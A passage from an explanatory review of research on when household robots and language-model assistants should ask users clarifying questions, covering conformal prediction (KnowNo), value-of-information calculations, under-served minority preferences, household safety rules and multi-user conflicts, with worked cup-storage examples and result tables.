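| Cup | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | Middle, top | Asks |
| Bowl | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Middle | Uses the middle shelf |

If the designer accepts only a 10% error rate, the position becomes 9 and the robot keeps every option with at least 0.10, so it asks about the bowl too.

The method works because the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes. Its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks when compared with theirs, so it has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. When it is, the options the robot keeps include the right action. The 80% figure holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor, since a worse model produces higher scores and the robot then asks more questions.

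The 80% is an average over all the sets of calibration scenes the designer might have collected. Ren and colleagues use 400 scenes and make the cut-off slightly stricter so they can be 99% confident of reaching the target with the set they have.

### How often KnowNo asks

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds up the model's probabilities, starting with the most likely option, until they pass a set total. They adjusted the simpler rule to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did, so that they could fairly compare how much each method asked. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked healthy food. In the other, a wheeled robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

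| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asking | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Never asking | 62% | 51% | Never |

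KnowNo met its targets of choosing the right plan 75% of the time when sorting food and 85% of the time in the kitchen. It also lowered the rate of asking by 14 percentage points in each test. But it still asked in two-thirds of the kitchen tasks, and at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. An owner would find so many questions tiring, although Ren and colleagues chose many of the instructions because they were ambiguous. With GPT-3.5 in place of Google's PaLM 2, the method would have asked in 86% of the kitchen tasks to reach the same accuracy.

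In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks, because it sometimes chose the correct action but failed to carry it out. The guarantee assumes that the robot can do whatever it chooses, has an accurate list of the objects in front of it, and gets correct answers from the user.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop the assumption that the robot can always carry out its choice. Their robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. A model that accepts images describes these results in words, and the descriptions become the options, together with "none of the above". If one result remains after calibration, the robot goes ahead. If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm and then learns from the correction.

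In one test, a robot arm had to put a cup into a bin marked "clean" or "dirty". Half the instructions were ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin". For these, asking questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a version that always used the model's first choice, and learning from corrections added another 15. There were only 20 ambiguous trials, so each gain amounts to about three trials. People also had to guide the arm less often than with two earlier methods.

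Other researchers have tried to have the robot ask fewer questions. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) trains the formula that produces the scores. The guarantee holds for any such formula, but a better one leaves fewer options. *CoFineLLM* (2025) applies KnowNo's calibration procedure to language models fine-tuned for robot planning.

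Ren and colleagues suggested aiming for as many single-option results as possible, because the robot doesn't ask when only one option is left. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the best method for this goal alone always leaves either the top option or the complete list. The robot would ask less often, but each question would list every option, such as every shelf in the kitchen. The paper therefore balances the number of single-option results against the length of the lists.

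### Asking about the wrong things

A robot can ask a reasonable number of questions and still ask them at the wrong times. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. One instruction in each pair is clear, such as "pour the coffee into a ceramic mug", and the other is ambiguous, such as "pour it into a mug" when the kitchen also has glass mugs.

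The ambiguous instructions fall into three groups, based on the knowledge needed to resolve them. About 42% depend on the user's preferences, and the robot should always ask about these. Another 42.5% depend on common sense, and the robot should mostly resolve these itself. For example, it shouldn't ask whether to wash vegetables before making a salad, because anyone who wants them unwashed would probably say so. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, where an unnecessary question does less harm than a wrong guess.

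Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods with four language models. The robot usually asked about nearly everything or nearly nothing, whatever the type of instruction. In pairs of one ambiguous and one clear instruction, KnowNo with GPT-4 left more options for the ambiguous one only 16% of the time, according to the paper's table. In the paper's text, the figure is below 10% for most methods. Both figures mean that the method seldom identified which of the two instructions needed a question.

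Ivanova and colleagues think the cause is overconfidence. The GPT models gave their top option a much higher probability than the others, so usually only that option was left. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and newer ones may do better. The instructions are also written as if the robot has no memory of the user, which makes every preference question look new. Even a better model could misjudge a user whose preferences differ from most people's.

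### The confident majority

Suppose a language model assigns a 95% probability to a household storing its cups upright, and 95% of households do. The model is perfectly calibrated here, because its confidence matches how often it is right. The entropy of its prediction is 0.29 bits, so a robot that asks only when entropy exceeds 0.5 bits stands every cup upright without checking with the user.

Of 1,000 households with this robot, 50 store their cups upside down, and in those homes the robot is wrong every time. As with the strict and casual towns, the overall error rate would be the same if every household wanted one cup in twenty upside down. Entropy is also the same in both cases, because it measures uncertainty about the next cup, not how much preferences vary from person to person.

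The problem gets worse for people outside the majority as the majority grows. The robot asks when households split 53% to 47%, so everybody gets what they want. When they split 95% to 5%, it doesn't ask, and people with the less common habit have to correct it.

Conformal prediction solves only part of this problem. Suppose a designer calibrates KnowNo in 400 kitchens with a target success rate of 85%, and the language model gives "upright" a probability of 95% in all of them. Each kitchen's score is one minus the probability given to the correct answer, so a kitchen with upright cups scores 0.05 and one with upside-down cups scores 0.95. The cut-off is the 341st-lowest score, because ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341.

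| Households that store cups upright | Kitchens scoring 0.05 | Kitchens scoring 0.95 | Cut-off | Options kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 212 | 188 | 0.95 | Both | The robot asks everyone |
| 95% | 380 | 20 | 0.05 | Upright | The robot asks nobody |

Calibration corrects the model's overconfidence in the first row but has nothing to correct in the second, where the model is right about people in general. In that second case, the robot satisfies 95% of households and exceeds its target of 85%, even though it satisfies none of those that store cups upside down.

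### A guarantee for the average household

The guarantee holds on average across all the households that the calibration scenes represent, which statisticians call *marginal coverage*. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the risk with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients. Those predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still reach 95% overall, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else.

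A stronger guarantee, called *conditional coverage*, would hold for every combination of features the doctor can observe, such as age and symptoms. Barber and colleagues explain that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible population when the features vary continuously. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews later attempts to get closer, which either settle for an approximate version or assume more about the data.

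Even full conditional coverage wouldn't help the households with upside-down cups. Until the robot has evidence of their preference, their kitchens look just like everyone else's. "Upright" is right for 95% of kitchens that look like this, so the robot meets this stronger guarantee even though it gets these households wrong.

A designer can protect small groups by setting a much lower error rate overall. Suppose the robot must be right for at least 85% of the households in any group that makes up 5% of the population. A 15% error rate in such a group adds 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75% to the overall error rate, so a target of 99.25% accuracy across all households is enough. In the cup example, the robot would then keep both options and ask.

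The robot would also keep many unlikely options for everything else it handles, and ask about most of them. Barber and colleagues prove that, when predicting numbers such as blood pressure, no method can do much better than this if its guarantee must hold for every possible group of a given size.

### Calibrating by answer, by group or by home

The designer can also calibrate each answer separately, which *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes as *class-conditional coverage*. For the cup, the designer sets a cut-off using only the 20 calibration kitchens with upside-down cups. The cut-off is the 18th-lowest score, since ⌈21 × 0.85⌉ = 18. All 20 scores are 0.95, so "upside down" stays on the list whenever its probability is at least 5%. The designer can do this for cups without changing how the robot handles other matters.

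The robot then asks all 1,000 households about their cups, and 950 give the answer it predicted. It can't ask only the other 50 because nothing distinguishes them in advance. For a habit as stable as cup orientation, one question per household is worth asking to spare 50 of them a daily annoyance. But KnowNo's procedure doesn't itself carry an answer over to the next cup, so the robot will ask again the next day unless the designer adds the answer to the model's prompt or to a personal model.

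Calibrating by group helps when the groups are known. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) explains that calibrating separately on groups that don't overlap gives each group its own guarantee, and that other methods handle overlapping groups. A manufacturer could calibrate by country, so that customs common in a small market aren't outweighed by those of a large one. But the guarantee is still an average within each country, so it doesn't protect someone whose habits differ from their neighbours'.

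The smallest possible group is a single home. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting its calibration scenes from its own user, who would tell it what they wanted in each one. Their 400 scenes took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks, which few owners would put up with. For a target of 85%, the formula can work with as few as six scenes, but the cut-off is then the highest of the six scores. One scene like the upside-down cup would set the cut-off at 0.95, and the robot would ask whenever a second option had a probability of 5% or more.

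Even a guarantee for one home would not cover every habit in it. If cups make up one in twenty of the robot's tasks, it could put every cup the wrong way up and still be right 95% of the time. The owner's labels are more useful as direct evidence of what the owner wants. If the owner marks "upside down" as the right answer for one cup, the robot can store the next one the same way.

### Listing the less likely intentions

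Sometimes a language model is confident because it hasn't considered the alternative. In another test, Yuan and colleagues tell the robot to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If every movement the robot generates puts the block in the right-hand hole, a model that simply picks an option will strongly favour that hole and overlook the possibility that the user is left-handed.

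Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, before it judges the options. The final probability of an option is

P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning)

Suppose the model gives "right-handed" 90% and "left-handed" 10%. If no available movement reaches the left-hand hole, "none of the above" gets 10% instead of almost nothing. In tests, this method balanced including the right options with avoiding unnecessary questions better than using the model's probabilities directly or having it reason step by step first.

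Listing the possible habits would help a model that assigns a 99% probability to storing cups upright when only 90% of households do. But if the model's 95% estimate is accurate, the list would include "upside down" at its correct probability of 5%, and the robot still wouldn't ask.

### Using unexplained behaviour as a warning

An owner's behaviour can show that their preferences differ from most people's. Peng and colleagues' system looks for an unstated preference when two demonstrations differ for no apparent reason, however confident the language model was beforehand. But someone who always stores cups upside down would give two matching demonstrations, so the system wouldn't look for a preference. To detect this preference, the robot should compare what the owner does with what it predicted they would do.

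Suppose 5% of households store every cup upside down. The rest store them upright, except that 2% of their cups end up the other way by accident. If the robot finds one upside-down cup in the cupboard, the probability that this is the household's habit becomes

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.72

The entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.85 bits, above the threshold of 0.5, so the robot asks. If the two cups were independent evidence, a second upside-down cup would raise the probability to 99%, and the robot would not need to ask. The entropy rule works here because the robot updated its prediction with evidence about this household before calculating the entropy. If it used only the general prior, it would never ask, however many cups its owner turned over.

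This remedy leaves the 950 majority households undisturbed, apart from the occasional accident. But it works only if the robot notices the evidence. If an owner turns the cups over while the robot is charging, and the robot doesn't look at them again, it will put the next load away upright. The robot would catch most of these cases by checking how the cups already stand in the cupboard before it puts away the first load.

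## Setting the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake

Entropy and conformal prediction can show how unsure a robot is, but not how much a mistake would matter. Suppose a robot is 53% sure that a plastic cup goes upright, and 53% sure that an antique teacup can go in the dishwasher. The entropy is the same in both cases, but the owner can simply turn the plastic cup over if the robot is wrong, while the dishwasher may ruin the teacup. To treat these cases differently, a designer has to assign a cost to each mistake and each question.

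### What an answer is worth

*Value of information* is the expected gain from knowing an answer before acting. It equals the expected loss if the robot acts now on its best guess, minus the expected loss if it acts after hearing the answer. The robot should ask if this value is greater than the loss from asking the question.

Suppose putting a cup away costs 1, and putting it away wrongly costs another 10. If the robot's prediction is right with probability p, the expected cost of acting now is

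p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

A perfectly reliable answer would reduce the cost to 1, so the answer is worth 10(1 − p). That is 4.7 when the robot is 53% sure and 0.5 when it is 95% sure. If a question costs 3, the robot should ask only in the first case.

An answer has value only if it could change what the robot does. Take the owner whose examples fitted two rules, one sorting cups and glasses by material and the other by use. A robot that gives each rule 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, so most entropy thresholds would make it ask. But both rules put a wine glass upside down, so the answer has no value if the robot only has a wine glass to put away. The answer becomes valuable when there is a glass teacup, because the two rules place it differently.

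### When the answer may be wrong

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) includes in its calculation the chance that a person will give an unhelpful or mistaken answer. The robot has just failed at a physical task, for example by dropping an object, and must decide whether to trust its own diagnosis and try a repair or ask a person what went wrong.

They measure costs in units of one retry. The right repair costs 1, the wrong one costs 10 more because the robot has to undo it and start over, and a question costs 3. After the question, there are three possibilities:

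| Answer | Probability | What the robot does | Cost after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | Makes the right repair | 1 |
| Useless | 15% | Falls back on its own diagnosis | 11 − 10p |
| Wrong | 5% | Makes the wrong repair | 11 |

The expected cost of asking is therefore

3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Acting costs 11 − 10p, as before. Acting and asking have equal costs when 5 = 8.5p, so the robot should ask if p is below about 0.59. If the robot is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

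The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a question. If a question costs 1 instead of 3, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.82. If it costs 6, the threshold drops to 0.24, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna's paper is about repairs, so applying the formula to preferences goes beyond it. For the cup, p is the probability that the robot's prediction suits this owner. If p is 53%, the expected cost is 5.7 for acting and 5.2 for asking, so the robot should ask, though the difference is small. If p is 95%, the expected cost is 1.5 for acting and 4.6 for asking, so it should act.

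The costs are assumptions, even for repairs. An upside-down cup probably doesn't cost its owner ten times as much as putting a cup away. If the penalty is 2 instead of 10, even a perfect answer about a single cup is worth at most 2, so it doesn't justify a question that costs 3.

### Models that ignore the price

Pathak and Krishna tested whether six fairly small, openly available models that accept images would, on their own, weigh the penalty for asking a question against the penalty for a mistake. The models saw pictures of a simulated robot arm's failures and chose whether to act or ask. Given the models' accuracy on dropped objects, the best policy was to ask only when the penalty for a question was below about 5.3. None of the models did this. Three asked every time, whatever the penalty, while a fourth, Llama, asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even though the penalty was sometimes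 low.

The models' stated confidence also didn't show when they needed help. When diagnosing dropped objects, one model always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 and another always gave 100. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend measuring a model's accuracy before deployment and calculating the threshold from that. For preferences, the measurement would be an average over other households, so, like KnowNo's guarantee, it wouldn't protect people with unusual habits.

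Questions helped the models that asked them. Four models that had done no better than always naming the most common cause reached 70% to 81% accuracy after one answer. But the simulated person's answers used much the same words as the list of causes. When Pathak and Krishna rephrased the answers more naturally, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another, while two others stayed fairly accurate. In one error, a model took "it skidded out" to mean that the object was missing.

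An owner might similarly answer a question about cups with "the rims get dusty", without saying "upside down". Suppose only 50% of answers lead the robot to the right choice, 15% are useless and 35% lead it to the wrong one. The expected cost of asking rises to 9 − 1.5p and the threshold drops from 0.59 to 0.24, so a robot that often misunderstands its owner should ask less.

Pathak and Krishna also let the robot consult its own sensors, at a cost of 0.5. For some models, this was the best choice when questions had a high cost. A household robot can do something similar by opening the cupboard. If seeing the cups already there raises its accuracy from 53% to 90%, looking and then acting costs 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, about half the cost of asking.

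### One answer for ten cups

These calculations ignore later decisions, but an answer about cup orientation also applies to the next cup. Pathak and Krishna don't consider repeated tasks, so the arithmetic here extends their example. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that its owner wants cups upright. It has ten cups to put away, and the owner wants all of them the same way up. Assume too that the owner answers reliably and corrects the first mistake, and that the robot remembers what it learns.

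| Strategy | Cost if the prediction is right (90%) | Cost if it is wrong (10%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act and never learn | 10 | 110 | 20 |
| Ask once, before the first cup | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Act and learn from the first correction | 10 | 20 | 11 |

For a single cup, a robot that is 90% sure should act. Over ten cups, if it can't learn from corrections, it should ask first. If it can learn from them, it should act, because the owner then has to correct it only when its prediction is wrong.

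For N cups, asking first costs N + 3, while acting and being corrected costs N + 10(1 − p) on average. N cancels out because both robots know the owner's preference after the first cup. Asking first therefore costs less only when 10(1 − p) is more than 3, that is, when p is below 0.7. A robot whose prediction has a 53% chance of being right should still ask, since for ten cups asking costs 13 and acting costs 14.7 on average.

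The same reasoning helps the 5% of households that store their cups upside down. If a robot can't learn from corrections, each cup it puts away without asking has an expected cost of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Over six cups, the expected cost equals that of one question, so a robot that will put away more than six should ask once. If it considered each cup separately, it would never ask. However, an owner has many other habits the robot could ask about.

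### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Owners won't always correct the robot. They may turn the cup over without saying anything, decide it isn't worth the trouble, or fail to notice. Suppose the owner corrects each wrong cup with probability c. If the robot's prediction is wrong, the expected number of wrong cups out of ten is

(1 − (1 − c)¹⁰) / c

| Chance that the owner corrects a wrong cup | Wrong cups out of ten, if the prediction is wrong | Average cost of acting first, at p = 0.9 | Ask first if p is below |
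|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 11.0 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 12.0 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 13.2 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 16.5 | 0.95 |
| Never | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0.97 |

Asking first has a cost of 13 in every row. For a robot that is 90% sure, asking first has the lower cost when the owner corrects fewer than about a third of the robot's mistakes.

This table counts an uncorrected mistake as 10, the same as a corrected one. That is reasonable for owners who turn their cups over in silence every evening, but too high for those who leave them because they don't care. The robot may be unable to tell these owners apart. If they correct 30% of wrong cups, a cup left alone should raise the robot's confidence only from 90% to

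0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.93

A robot that takes silence as approval would conclude that it had been right all along.

In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) have a robot act without instructions and a simulated resident respond. They compare the resident's work with what it would have been without the robot. A correct action reduces that work, while a wrong one can add to it.

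Their test uses daily routines in three simulated households, and GPT-4o-mini plays the resident. When the robot moves something unexpectedly, the resident can leave it there, put it back, or carry it to where they will need it next. GPT-4o-mini is prompted to minimise its own effort and given examples. A mug by the coffee maker can stay there, but raw steak in a kitchen cabinet has to go back in the fridge. If the robot puts a plate in the cupboard shortly before a meal, the resident takes it straight to the table. A second, scripted resident doesn't respond to the robot and collects things from wherever it left them.

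The results are percentages of the actions the resident would have taken without the robot. Net savings are the actions the robot made unnecessary, minus those the resident took to undo its mistakes. Disrupted actions are ones the resident still had to take, but starting from the wrong place.

| Method | Net savings, responsive resident | Disrupted, responsive resident | Net savings, scripted resident | Disrupted, scripted resident |
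|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP, Patel and Chernova's method | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini making the predictions | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Perfect knowledge of the routine | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

STREAK, an earlier method, made the responsive resident take about 160 extra actions for every 100 they would have taken alone. It scored 0.68 out of 1 on recordings of people's routines, where nobody could respond to its mistakes, but only 0.002 on the same measure with the responsive resident.

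GAP groups the resident's movements into goals, such as making breakfast, and learns the usual steps and times for each. It also estimates how often the resident builds on a placement instead of undoing it, and avoids repeating a placement the resident has just rejected. Rejected actions appear to be useful training data, since net savings with the scripted resident fell by 14.3 percentage points when Patel and Chernova removed them.

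The experiment shows that acting first can create far more work than it saves if the robot handles corrections badly, but not how often real people leave mistakes alone. GPT-4o-mini simulated the residents, and it left misplaced objects alone because its prompt instructed it to avoid effort. Patel and Chernova don't report how often this happened, and they call for studies with real users. Their simulation also tracks only where objects are, so an upside-down cup on the right shelf wouldn't count as a mistake.

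### Estimating the value of a question in words

The cup has two possible orientations and a simple penalty, but most requests have no ready-made list of options and costs. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model to fill in the missing parts. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. The model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
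2. It suggests questions and simulates the user's answer to each one under every possibility on the list.
3. After each simulated answer, it updates the weights, chooses an action and scores the result.
4. It asks the best question if the expected score, minus the cost of asking and answering, is higher than the score for acting now.

If the user can correct the assistant, the value of acting also includes what the assistant could achieve on a second attempt. That makes REVOIR's choice similar to the one in the ten-cup example.

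Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text simulation in which an assistant cooks meals for users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. When its prompt included examples of some users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for those users and 56.0% for new users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

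REVOIR was also about six percentage points more accurate than an assistant that always asked. Without the examples, it was only about as accurate as that assistant, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. The extra accuracy therefore seems to come from knowing what other people want, while the method's main benefit is avoiding unnecessary questions.

ADAPT didn't let users correct the assistant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested corrections, but only in a text task where an assistant answers ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in a film with several versions. They varied the number of words users were willing to read and write per message. The table shows results for a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

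| Method | Questions, corrections impossible | Questions, corrections possible | Corrections | Total, corrections possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 11.86 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when it could rely on corrections, and its answers were slightly better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that it needed fewer questions and corrections in total, which was true at six of the seven word limits they tried, but at the lowest limit the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24. The entropy rule asked more questions when corrections were possible because it cannot take them into account.

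These results support acting first when corrections are easy, but they come from a text assistant. Its users can correct a wrong answer by typing a sentence, whereas a robot's owner may have to empty a cupboard to undo a mistake. REVOIR also treats the chance of a correction as the chance that its leading interpretation is wrong, which in effect assumes that users correct every mistake.

A check with human annotators casts doubt on that assumption. Nine annotators read conversations as if they were the user and said whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They accepted ten of 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Six of those ten seemed satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. The sample is small and the annotators didn't need the answers for anything, but real users may well accept more wrong answers than simulated users do.

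### The cost to people with unusual habits

The strategy with the lowest average cost can still work badly for some households. In the ten-cup example, suppose the robot learns from its first correction. If it acts first, the cost is 10 for nine households in ten and 20 for the tenth. If it asks first, the cost is 13 for all ten. Asking first therefore lowers the tenth household's cost by 7 but raises the cost for the other nine by 3 each, or 27 in total.

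Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this conflict in text and image generators, which fill in whatever the user leaves out. In their model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Each preference has some probability of departing from the group's usual taste. The system asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, and the user's score is

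U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. In this version, a question costs as much as a wrong guess.

Suppose the preferences are ten household habits. The majority group contains 90% of households, and each habit has a 90% chance of following the group's usual pattern. The figures below apply Park and colleagues' model to this invented case, with the cost of a question set at either 1 or 0.3.

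| Questions asked | Habits right, majority household | Habits right, minority household | Average score, question costs 1 | Average score, question costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |

If a question costs 1, the robot does best on average by asking nothing, although a minority household then gets only one habit in ten as it wants. Park and colleagues prove more generally that when one group is small enough, asking no questions can be best on average, however closely people follow their group's tastes. They describe minority users in this situation as systematically under-served.

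With a penalty of 0.3 per question, asking two questions is better than asking none, but asking only one is worse. A single answer that fits the minority pattern leaves the odds even, because it is just as likely to come from a majority household with one unusual habit, so the robot has no reason to change its other nine guesses. After two such answers, the probability of a minority household is 90%, and the robot changes its guesses about the other eight habits. REVOIR calculates the value of only one question at a time, a limitation that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that did so here would reject the first question and never ask the second.

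Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The system had to work out whether each kind was among a person's top two. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, the average score didn't rise above its starting level until the third question, and it was highest with four.

They then gave more weight to poorly served users by replacing the average score with

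W = average of U^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0, this is the ordinary average, and as γ rises, low scores count for more. For the sushi data, the best number of questions stayed at four for small values of γ, then rose to nine at γ = 5 and all ten at γ = 10. A designer therefore has to decide how much worse off some users may be for the convenience of the rest before using the data to choose the number of questions.

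Concern for the worst-off doesn't always mean asking more questions. In the theoretical model, where each question lowers the score as much as a wrong guess, asking about everything leaves every user with a score of 0. When γ is very high, the model's best policy is to ask nothing and hedge by mixing the tastes of both groups. Such a robot might store the cups as the majority does and the plates as the minority does, so that fewer households find everything wrong.

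### When a wrong answer could cause serious harm

So far, the person who answers the question has also been the one who pays for the mistake. That changes when a mistake could injure someone or damage another person's property. A designer might try to handle these cases by raising the penalty in Pathak and Krishna's formula, but this works less well than one might expect:

| Extra cost of a mistake | Ask if p is below |
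|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |
| Any higher amount | About 0.94 |

The threshold stops rising because 5% of the answers are wrong and the robot follows them. Suppose a robot finds a cup of clear liquid and is 95% sure it is water and not cleaning fluid. If serving cleaning fluid has a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is 51 if the robot acts and 61.5 if it asks. By this formula it should serve the drink, which is plainly the wrong decision. The robot should have another option, such as leaving the cup alone and pouring a fresh glass of water. Even with a penalty of 5, that is far better than serving the drink or asking.

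Several recent robot designs include safety rules that apply whatever the user wants. *LEASH* (2026) lists rules for a robot's planner, including one that a user's approval doesn't override a hard safety limit. Another rule distinguishes an unsafe goal from an unsafe way of reaching an acceptable goal, and requires the robot to look for a safer way to give the user the same result. For instance, if the owner asks for a broken cup, the robot can set it down nearby so that nobody has to grip a sharp edge.

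*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) starts with six principles that are the same everywhere, including never physically harming anyone and respecting other people's property and spaces. A language model turns these into specific rules for the objects around the robot before it processes the user's instruction, so the instruction can't influence how it writes the rules.

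Unlike the common-sense filter described earlier, these limits should hold whatever the owner's habits are. The filter is a guess about taste, so a robot can learn to make an exception for an owner's chilled beer mugs. But it shouldn't learn to leave cleaning fluid in a drinking cup, however consistently the owner does so.

The limits still need careful wording. *IS-Bench* (2025), a test of household safety, gives "store food and medicine separately" as an example of a good guideline. An owner who keeps their pills in a mug beside the tea would break this guideline. In a home with small children, the robot should probably insist on moving the pills, but an adult living alone may have put them there as a reminder. Following the distinction in *LEASH*, the robot could leave the pills in the mug and suggest a different shelf.

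*CATWAY* (2026) has a rule against carrying out any instruction that foreseeably damages objects. Read literally, it would stop a robot from breaking an old mug for a mosaic, even if the mug's owner asked. When the only likely loss is the user's own mug, there is a good case for letting the user decide.

### Other people in the home

If two flatmates disagree about whether to store their shared cups upright or upside down, neither one's answer is enough for a robot to decide. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes a procedure for such conflicts. Each user marks every option as wanted, unwanted or neutral, and gives reasons. If the preferences conflict, the system maps which reasons count for or against each option and uses the result to choose one.

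*COMMET* (2025) deals with conflicts that arise during a task, such as when another person is using the space or object the robot needs. It gives GPT-4o five examples of how the user resolved earlier conflicts and asks it to choose the option that best fits the user's preferences. This makes sense if the robot only has to choose between waiting and coming back later. It is less suitable if the user prefers to push someone else's things aside, because the prediction reflects the user's wishes and not the other person's.

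A designer also has to decide whose interests count. *RobotValues* (2026), a set of test scenarios in which human values conflict, requires each scenario to list everyone the robot's decision materially affects and to leave out residents who merely live in the home. By that standard, the robot needn't consult the whole family about one person's cup, but it should consider the flatmate whose mug it is about to throw away.

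Sometimes the right response depends on who is asking. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots' social behaviour, a robot shouldn't give household items to outsiders such as a delivery person. A resident and a visitor may ask for a mug in the same words, so the robot has to know who is speaking.

Patel and Chernova suggest that a robot serving several people will need some hierarchy of control or ownership, with fixed legal and ethical constraints at the top, and that relatives, caregivers and doctors may also set limits. A caregiver might want cups on a low shelf so an elderly resident can keep making their own tea, while the resident prefers the old shelf above the sink. Patel and Chernova call this kind of choice a genuine ethical problem. The robot could not learn whose wish should prevail by asking either person.

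Asking the user may help very little when an object belongs to someone else, even if the answer is honest and clear. When a user says that another person's chipped mug can go in the bin, the robot learns what the user wants, but not whether the owner agrees. If users have taught the robot who owns what, it can ask the owner. Otherwise, it should leave the mug where it is, since it can still throw it away later.

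## Getting a language model to ask and to use the answer

A household robot may calculate that a question is worth asking and still not ask it. In many designs, a language model chooses the robot's next step, and the model may skip the question and stand the cup upright because people often do. It may also ask which way up the cup goes, get the answer "upside down", and stand the cup upright anyway. A rule for when to ask does not help in either case. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make language models ask questions and act on the answers.

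### Breakfast for sixteen simulated users

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems with the cooking test that the REVOIR researchers later used. The test has eight breakfast tasks, such as making an omelette or preparing toast and coffee, and sixteen simulated users. Each user has about 14 preferences, of which about 5.5 apply to any one task. For example, one user wants coffee iced, another wants the cereal in the bowl before the milk, and a third eats at a standing desk.

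The kitchen exists only as text. The assistant starts with a list of rooms and furniture, has to search for the food and utensils, and types actions such as "open cabinet". It can also type a question, which a second language model answers from the user's list of preferences. Afterwards, a small program for each preference checks whether the assistant satisfied it, violated it or never had occasion to do either. The score is

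satisfaction rate = satisfied / (satisfied + violated)

If the assistant never makes the tea, every preference about tea counts as violated, so the score also depends on whether it finishes the job.

The table shows results for users whose preferences played no part in training. Every method uses Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
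| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE, retrained on its own best attempts | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Untrained model, free to ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| ReAct, which writes out its reasoning between actions | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, Patel and colleagues' method | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Has the user's preferences in its prompt | 65.5% | 0 |

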